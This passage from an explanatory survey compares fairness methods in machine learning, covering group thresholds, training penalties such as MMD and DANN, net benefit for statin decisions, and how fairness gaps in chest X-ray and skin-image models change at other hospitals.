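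Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of five census datasets, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. The datasets had between 0.6 million and 2.3 million rows, and the sensitive attribute was race, in four groups. They then chose the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and adjusted only that model's thresholds. At every level of fairness, this model was at least as accurate as the others, within the margin of error. The result also held with only two groups and on a survey of medical spending.

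On three of the five datasets, a boosted-tree model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. A developer who follows this advice should therefore include such models in the search and judge them after unprocessing.

The study provides less evidence about the penalties in the earlier sections. It covered two ways of altering the data, the two reduction methods and FairGBM, but no penalty that compares score distributions, such as MMD or HSIC. It measured only equalized odds, at the chosen thresholds, and used no images or text. Each of its five census datasets also had a validation set of roughly 120,000 people or more. A bank with 20 defaulters in its smaller group could not set thresholds nearly as precisely.

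For demographic parity, the OT-FairBoost experiments were closer, since post-processing left no gap but the penalty was slightly more accurate.

### Scores that have lost information

Post-processing can use only the information in the score. In an example from Woodworth and colleagues, the classifier relied on group membership, which predicted the outcome correctly for 95% of people, and ignored a legitimate feature that did so for 90%. Correcting its yes/no decisions therefore left it no more accurate than a coin toss.

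A good probability score avoids this failure. If half of all applicants repay and group and feature are independent given the outcome, the true probabilities are as follows.

| Group | Has the feature | Probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 99.4% |
| 1 | No | 67.9% |
| 0 | Yes | 32.1% |
| 0 | No | 0.6% |

With a shared cutoff of 50%, the bank approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. With a cutoff of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0, it approves exactly the people who have the feature. That rule is 90% accurate and satisfies equalized odds, so separate cutoffs recover the best fair classifier.

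Woodworth and colleagues showed that correcting a model after training can still give a less accurate result than training a fair model if the model can't use all the information. Suppose a linear model may use only one input. Ordinary training selects the group, and correcting the model afterward gives a constant prediction with a squared error of 0.25. A fair model that used the feature instead would have an error of 0.09. They conclude that, in general, fairness has to be part of training.

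Cruz and Hardt reply that such cases did not arise in their data, probably because boosted trees already produce nearly ideal scores on tabular data. The disagreement is therefore largely about how good the scores are. Unlike thresholds, a FRAPPÉ module also takes the features as inputs, so it can use a feature that the frozen model ignored.

### Net benefit in preventing heart disease

Even a bank or hospital that can equalize error rates might not want to. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, compared models by how much good the decisions based on them would do. They used US insurance claims to predict the ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke and related death in people aged 40 to 75 who had never taken statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs). Guidelines recommend considering statins when this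 risk reaches 7.5% and classify 20% as high risk.

In its standard form, net benefit at a threshold t is

true positives per person − false positives per person × t/(1 − t)

The last factor reflects the harm of unnecessary treatment. At a threshold of 7.5% it is 0.081, so treating one person who would have had a heart attack or stroke is worth treating about 12 who would not. At 20% it is 0.25, and the number falls from 12 to four. Pfohl and colleagues used a variant that assumes statins cut everyone's risk by 27.5%.

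If a model is calibrated in every group, and treatment has the same benefits and harms in each, the same threshold is best for all of them. Any method that equalizes error rates then has to move at least one group away from its best threshold, unless the rates are already equal. This argument counts against the group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues as well as against training penalties.

The researchers trained neural networks with an MMD penalty for equalized odds, much like the one in the 2020 hospital study. As the penalty's weight grew, the differences in error rates between racial and ethnic groups shrank towards zero, but AUROC fell in every group. At weights of 0.01 and 0.056, net benefit hardly changed, and calibration improved because the unpenalized model had slightly overestimated risk. At weights of 1.78 and 10, net benefit fell clearly in every group.

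Most of that loss came from poor calibration. Strong penalties squeezed the scores towards the average risk, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Adjusting each group's threshold to correct for this recovered much of the net benefit. After the same adjustment, no penalized model did better than the unpenalized one. Penalizing group differences in AUROC or log loss, or training for the worst-served group, did not consistently help either.

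Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend well-calibrated models that predict well for every group, with thresholds based on the benefits and harms of treatment. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 74 papers that measure requirements such as fairness alongside accuracy, and found that only Pfohl and colleagues' paper made a concrete recommendation on using such a metric to improve a system. A developer can also build the clinical threshold into training, as Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, do with a smooth approximation of net benefit.

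The recommendation assumes that the recorded outcomes are equally accurate in every group, which is false when doctors miss more cases in one of them. It also assumes that the clinic can treat everyone above the threshold. If it can't, the threshold has to rise above the ideal. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) points out that giving the worst-served group a threshold closer to the ideal can then raise that group's net benefit, though possibly lowering the total. The benefit to patients can therefore justify different thresholds, without aiming for equal error rates.

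### Selecting the top k cases

Programs often have limited capacity. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, studied four that could help only a fixed number of cases, k, and so picked the k with the highest scores.

| Program | Cases selected | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 | Race |
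| Housing safety inspections, San Jose | 500 | Median income |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | Age relative to school grade |
| Help for school projects at risk of going unfunded, US | 1,000 | Poverty level |

The fairness measure was recall, the share of people who needed help that the model selected. Recall differed between groups by 30% to 100% in models chosen only for accuracy.

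Lamba and colleagues tried a training constraint from Zafar and colleagues that equalizes false negative rates, and therefore recall. It reduced the differences only slightly in three programs and increased them for the students in El Salvador. The constraint applied at the classifier's default boundary, a score of around 0.5, but a different cutoff selected the k cases. Lamba and colleagues present this as a mismatch between the method and the problem, not a general failure of training constraints.

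Group-specific thresholds removed most of the differences with almost no loss of precision, the share of selected cases that needed help. The researchers used one period's data to work out how many of the k places each group should get, then applied those numbers to a later period. They think precision fell so little because, when far more people need help than the program can reach, there are many equally precise ways to fill the places.

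A threshold-free penalty would in principle have avoided the mismatch, because it is designed to equalize recall across groups at every shared cutoff, including the one that selects exactly k cases. The program could also change k without retraining, whereas group thresholds have to be recalculated for each new k.

The penalty might have been too weak at the scores that determine decisions, as MinDiff may have been in Google's content classifier. El Salvador's program could reach 10,000 of about 300,000 students a year, and about a quarter of students dropped out, so recall could not exceed roughly 13%. If recall was 8% in one group and 12% in the other, and the distributions otherwise matched, the squared MMD would be at most 0.0032. A λ large enough to close that gap would also act on lower scores, which don't affect who is selected. A penalty restricted to high scores would suit the program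 better. Lamba and colleagues did not test threshold-free penalties, so this is a prediction.

### Networks that recognize the group

Unlike group thresholds, a penalized model can be used without knowing anyone's group, which can matter legally as well as practically. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the US employment discrimination law, forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests, even as affirmative action. A penalized model applies one cutoff to everyone, so it may seem to treat the groups alike.

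In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does. They trained image networks on CelebA photographs to predict attributes such as smiling, with a penalty on the squared difference in mean scores between groups. They then froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier to predict the group from its last layer.

A person's group was usually easier to infer when the penalty was stronger. This held for 71 of 72 pairs of predicted and sensitive attributes, and the trend was statistically significant for 62. When the task was to predict which people annotators had called attractive, accuracy at inferring a person's sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

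The product-review models trained with the unconditional penalty probably did the same with sentiment. When base rates differ, a network can equalize the average scores with the least loss of accuracy if it can tell the groups apart.

Lohaus and colleagues then built a network that does this explicitly. It has one output for the task and another that estimates the person's group, and the final score is a weighted sum of the two. With suitable weights, this network reproduced the penalized network's decisions about as well as a second penalized network trained from a different random start did.

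The researchers used the copy to estimate how many decisions depended on the group. For each person, they replaced the estimated group with the typical value for the other sex. In the fairest models for attractiveness, this changed up to 30% of decisions, while retraining the network from a new random start changed about 7%. For smiling, where the penalty only reduced the gap from 15 to 10 points, few decisions changed, and they could not tell whether the network treated the sexes differently.

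The open version was also easier to control. Lohaus and colleagues aimed for an 80% cut in the demographic parity gap on eight tasks. The network with two outputs achieved this on all eight, and the penalty on one. Accuracy was similar where both succeeded. The two-output network could also be tested with new weights without retraining, while the penalty required training a new network for each λ.

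They argue that such penalized networks show disparate treatment, the US legal term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and are likely to be unlawful in many US settings. They want the law to change so that developers can use fairness methods openly. European law gives more room for correcting indirect discrimination.

So a model's scores can still depend on the group even when every group has the same cutoff. This also applies to FRAPPÉ, whose corrections were correlated with sex on Adult and with race on COMPAS, as expected from a module trained to close gaps between those groups.

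Conditional penalties can also have this effect. In an example Hardt and colleagues constructed around wealth, the best score that satisfies equalized odds is wealth minus an adjustment for the applicant's group, which they call "corrective discrimination". In their other example, equalized odds removes the score's reliance on a stand-in for the group.

Lohaus and colleagues caution that their findings concern some methods on some datasets. They studied demographic parity in photographs, where a person's sex is usually easy to see. A bank's application form may reveal much less, which would make it harder for a penalized model to infer the group and probably to close the gap without losing accuracy.

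## Chest X-ray models tested at other hospitals

Most experiments on fairness penalties test a model on new cases from the same source as its training data. A hospital that buys a model usually has different patients, scanners and records from the hospital that supplied the training images. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how fairness changes when a model is used at a different hospital.

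### 3,456 models from one hospital's images

The researchers trained their models on 70% of a set of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. Each model had one of four tasks: to detect an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid around the lungs (effusion) or a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), or to recognize a scan with no finding. The sensitive attribute was age, race, sex, or sex and race combined. They used six training methods, with 12 settings for each method and three random starts for each setting, for a total of 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 models.

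The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from Stanford, Alicante in Spain, Hanoi and two collections from Bethesda, Maryland. The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the model missed. That share is the false negative rate for the three diseases and the false positive rate for "no finding", where a false positive means calling an ill patient healthy. In both cases the criterion is equal opportunity among the ill.

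### DANN and CDANN

Two of the six methods act as fairness penalties. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) was built to make a model work across different kinds of data, and Yang and colleagues used it with demographic groups in place of data sources. It is adversarial training on the network's internal representation, which Google's teams tried before MinDiff. With a second classifier predicting the patient's group, the network minimizes

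disease loss − λ × group-prediction loss

If the representation contains no information about the group, the second classifier can only guess. With two groups of equal size, its log loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, and a lower loss means some information about the group remains. DANN therefore penalizes group information in the representation across all patients.

CDANN, the conditional version, does the same within each outcome class. This matters when disease rates differ between groups. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, reports that 64% of the Boston scans of patients aged 18 to 40 had no finding, compared with 23% for those aged 80 to 100. A model that recognizes healthy scans perfectly must therefore encode something about age, which DANN penalizes and CDANN does not.

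DANN and CDANN both act on the representation from which the score is computed. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) explain how this affects the score in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* If the representation is independent of the group, so is every score computed from it, which gives demographic parity. If the representation is independent of the group within each outcome class, the score satisfies equalized odds. A score can meet either criterion without the representation meeting the corresponding condition, so both methods require more than a penalty on the score does.

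Two of the other methods, ReSample and GroupDRO, change how much each group counts in training. ReSample rebalances the data, and GroupDRO puts more emphasis on the group with the highest loss. The remaining two are ordinary training and averaging the network's weights over time.

### Results at the training hospital

On new images from Boston, the share of enlarged hearts that ordinary models missed differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Across the tasks, age gaps reached 30 points.

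DANN and GroupDRO closed the 20-point gap with a similar AUROC. ReSample reduced the gaps only in some settings. When Yang and colleagues trained models to predict 14 labels at once, both DANN and CDANN produced fair models with little loss of AUROC. On data from the training hospital, the penalties therefore worked about as well as the best reweighting method, and the study gives no reason to prefer CDANN to DANN.

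For "no finding", models with smaller fairness gaps also had larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex. The Stanford hospital records showed the same conflict between equalized odds and calibration. The fairer models also had lower average precision.

### Results at other hospitals

Models that were accurate in Boston were generally accurate elsewhere too, but their fairness was much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the researchers correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps on outside data.

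| Correlation between gaps at home and away | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |

For fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98, so a hospital could safely have picked the model that was fairest in Boston. For collapsed lungs, with sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50, and the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be the least fair elsewhere.

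Some of this is probably noise. The comparison for sex and race was between White men and Black women, and the Boston test set had 5,027 images of Black women. At a disease rate of 1.5%, about 75 of those images showed a collapsed lung. If a model misses 30% of cases, the standard error of the gap is about 5.5 percentage points. Noise of this size can weaken a correlation but does not easily make it negative.

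Penalties may still help at other hospitals despite the poor correlation. For each method, Yang and colleagues took the model with the smallest gap in Boston, excluding models with a much lower AUROC than the best ordinarily trained one. They compared its gap on outside data with that of the fairest model they could have chosen if they had known those data. Over 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, DANN came closest to that fairest model on average, ahead of CDANN, ReSample, GroupDRO and ordinary training.

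The study reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN's lead over ordinary training. A rank test on 42 combinations could not produce a p-value that small even if DANN did better in all of them, so the researchers probably ran the test on their 1,000 bootstrap resamples, where any consistent difference gives a tiny p-value. The result is good evidence that DANN was better on average in these data, but the p-value doesn't show how much better.

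### Splitting a changed gap between the groups

To see where a new gap comes from, Yang and colleagues split it into parts:

gap away = gap at home + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

One example is a model trained without a penalty at Stanford to recognize scans with no finding, then tested in Boston. At Stanford, the share of ill patients it called healthy was 0.1 points lower for women than for men. In Boston, it was 3.2 points higher for women. The share had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which accounts for the Boston gap apart from rounding.

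The formula is an accounting identity, so it does not identify a cause. It shows that a model with no gap at its original hospital can still have one elsewhere if the move affects one group more than the other. This unequal effect accounted for a significant part of the gap at the new hospitals in every setting studied.

The threshold may have contributed. The researchers chose it separately for each dataset to maximize the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Scans with no finding made up 10% of the images at Stanford and 40% in Boston, so the best threshold probably differed. Only threshold-free equalized odds would have ruled out a new gap caused by a change in threshold.

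### If only the disease rates changed

The link between group and disease differs between hospitals, as the preprint's figures for Boston and Stanford show.

| Finding | Groups | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Black, White | 17.6%, 15.5% | 19.6%, 11.5% |
| Fluid around the lungs | Black, White | 13.4%, 24.0% | 31.7%, 39.4% |
| Collapsed lung | Aged 18–40, 80–100 | 3.6%, 3.0% | 12.5%, 5.0% |
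| No finding | Women, men | 42.6%, 37.2% | 10.2%, 9.9% |

Suppose the two hospitals differed only in how common the illness was in each group, so that ill Black patients, for example, had the same kinds of X-rays at both. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved that a model that satisfies equalized odds at one hospital then satisfies it exactly at the other. A true positive rate depends only on the scores of ill patients. If their images have the same distribution at both hospitals, so do their scores, however many ill patients there are. The same argument applies to false positive rates, which depend only on the scores of patients without the illness.

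Demographic parity at one hospital does not carry over to another, because the share of patients flagged depends on the disease rate. With the rates in the table, a model that flags 80% of patients with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others, in both groups, would flag 30.6% of Black and 29.3% of White patients in Boston, and 31.8% and 26.9% at Stanford. The parity gap grows from 1.3 to 4.9 points while the equalized odds gap stays at zero. Asiaee and Aryan also proved that a model that does better than chance in both groups cannot satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of disease rates, unless the changes in the two groups' rates are in a fixed proportion.

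Both 2026 papers tested this by artificially changing the disease rates. In Asiaee and Aryan's simulation, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 while the parity gap rose from almost zero to over 0.2. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal disease rates across groups, then tested them on data with very unequal rates. The parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19 with the unconditional method, while the equalized odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03 with the conditional method.

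This strongly supports conditional penalties, and it agrees with the theory Makar and D'Amour tested on X-rays, which concerns robustness when an association changes. A developer who needs demographic parity has to correct the model at each new site. Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating each group's disease rate from unlabeled local data and resetting the group thresholds. On the Adult census data, resampled to change the rates, this reduced the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 but also lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. The method requires knowing every new person's group.

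The theorem implies that if only disease rates had changed and the threshold had stayed fixed, every model, with or without a penalty, would have had the same gap in error rates at other hospitals as where it was trained. The correlations would then have been close to 1, apart from noise. Half were below 0.5, so something else must have changed as well, even allowing for the new thresholds. Yang and colleagues also balanced their test data to equalize disease rates across groups, and significant gaps remained.

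### Skin conditions in the United States and Colombia

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, by researchers at Google and DeepMind, examined what else can change. One of its examples is a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The team trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service with 17 sites in two US states, and counted an answer as correct if the true condition was among the network's top three predictions. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 points on new US cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

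The team drew a causal diagram in which age and sex influence the skin condition, and all three influence the photographs. For each variable, they then weighted the cases so that its causes had the same distribution in both countries, and tested whether the variable itself differed between the countries.

- Age differed. The median patient was 40 in the US data and 44 in Colombia.
- The conditions differed among people of the same age and sex, significantly so for three of the 27 categories. Among women over 65, the US data had more eczema and psoriasis.
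- The photographs differed even among people of the same age and sex with the same condition. For one common diagnosis in older women, the median number of photographs per case was three in the US and five in Colombia.

The photographs differ between the two sites, so equalized odds was not guaranteed to carry over. Demographic parity was not guaranteed to either, because it requires each group's photographs as a whole to have the same distribution at both sites, and the difference in medical conditions violates that requirement. A penalty that had worked perfectly on the US data could therefore still have failed in Colombia. The team warns that its tests depend on the number of cases, so passing them does not show that a variable is stable.

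The dermatology network had no fairness correction, but the same study tried one on intensive-care records from Boston. The model predicted whether a patient would stay more than three days. The team developed it on general and surgical units and tested it on two cardiac units of the same hospital. After training, they adjusted its predictions to equalize the odds across age groups, and the equalized-odds gap on the original units fell to 0.00001. On the cardiac units, the correction raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.16. The correction also reduced the difference in accuracy between age groups from 7 points to 0.8 on the original units, but the difference was 11.4 points on the cardiac units.

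This was post-processing, so it is indirect evidence about penalties. But whether equalized odds carries over depends on the patients' data, not on how the model came to satisfy the criterion. A penalty could do better only by leading the network to rely on features that are more stable between units, which post-processing cannot do.

### Choosing a model that encodes less about the group

A developer rarely has data from the hospitals that will use a model, so Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model using only the developer's own data. Two rules led to smaller fairness gaps on outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the developer's data. Both select the model whose internal representation contains the least information about the patient's group. To apply them, a developer uses a simple classifier to predict the group from each model's representation,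 as Lohaus and colleagues did, and picks the model for which the classifier performs worst.

A plausible reason is that a network that recognizes a patient's age or race can use it as a shortcut, and the shortcut's link to disease changes between hospitals. In Boston, networks that encoded more about the group had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, and 0.59 for collapsed lungs and sex.

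Parikh and colleagues dispute the idea that a model should encode nothing about the group. They trained models on X-rays from Stanford after removing half of the women with the disease, which made the disease much more common among the men. They found that most well-known methods fail to remove group information, so they used one that maps the two groups' representations onto a common distribution. The table gives the results for edema, or fluid in the lungs. The third column is the AUROC of a classifier that predicts sex from the representation, and the last is the difference between the sexes in how far the average prediction was from the actual rate.

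| Training | AUROC for edema | AUROC for sex | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Difference in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Unconditional removal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Conditional removal | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even unconditional removal halved the equalized odds gap on these images, but it usually did harm on tabular data. In a Dutch census dataset, it raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71, while conditional removal reduced the gap to 0.03 with an AUROC of 0.89.

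These results may be compatible with Yang and colleagues' advice. Ordinary networks encode far more about sex or age than they need to detect disease, and removing the excess helps. DANN may have done well because it removed only part of this information, which is how Parikh and colleagues explain earlier successes of such methods in general. Removing the rest also removes information about the disease itself. A developer could measure how well a classifier predicts the group from each model's encoding among patients with the same diagnosis, then choose the model for which the prediction is least accurate. Neither study tested this rule at a new hospital.

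### When removing group information helps

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect mixed results. If information about the group helps an ideal model predict the label in the training data, it will also help on new data from the same source, so removing it can only lower accuracy there. If it does not help, the ideal model ignores it and there is nothing to remove. Removal can therefore improve accuracy only if the new data differ from the training data in certain ways.

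They tested an adversarial method in 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the eye. They biased one group's training data by either dropping cases, corrupting images or changing labels, then tested the models on data without the bias. The adversary improved accuracy for the affected group only when the images were corrupted and the group was easy to recognize from them. When the group was hard to recognize, the adversary substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. Age and sex are easy to recognize from a chest X-ray, which may be why DANN did well in Yang and colleagues' tests.

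In real deployments the bias is rarely known, and evidence from them is scarce. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, a 2026 review of 78 studies, reports that only 35% tested a model on data from another center and 14% compared its accuracy between groups of mothers. None had validated a fairness correction prospectively, on patients who came in after the researchers had finalized the method.

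Accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points in the 27 studies that tested elsewhere, according to *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026).

A gap can also shrink at a new site. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) concerns models that outline the heart in MRI scans. On outside data, the uncorrected model showed no significant bias, which surprised the researchers, and the corrected models did about as well as they had on the original data. Cropping the images before outlining the heart helped most, and it improved accuracy for both groups. This fits the view that finding the cause of a gap matters more than penalizing it.

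Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside testing of clinical AI models and relied on the developer's assessment. They recommended that hospitals keep measuring each group's error rates while a model is in use.
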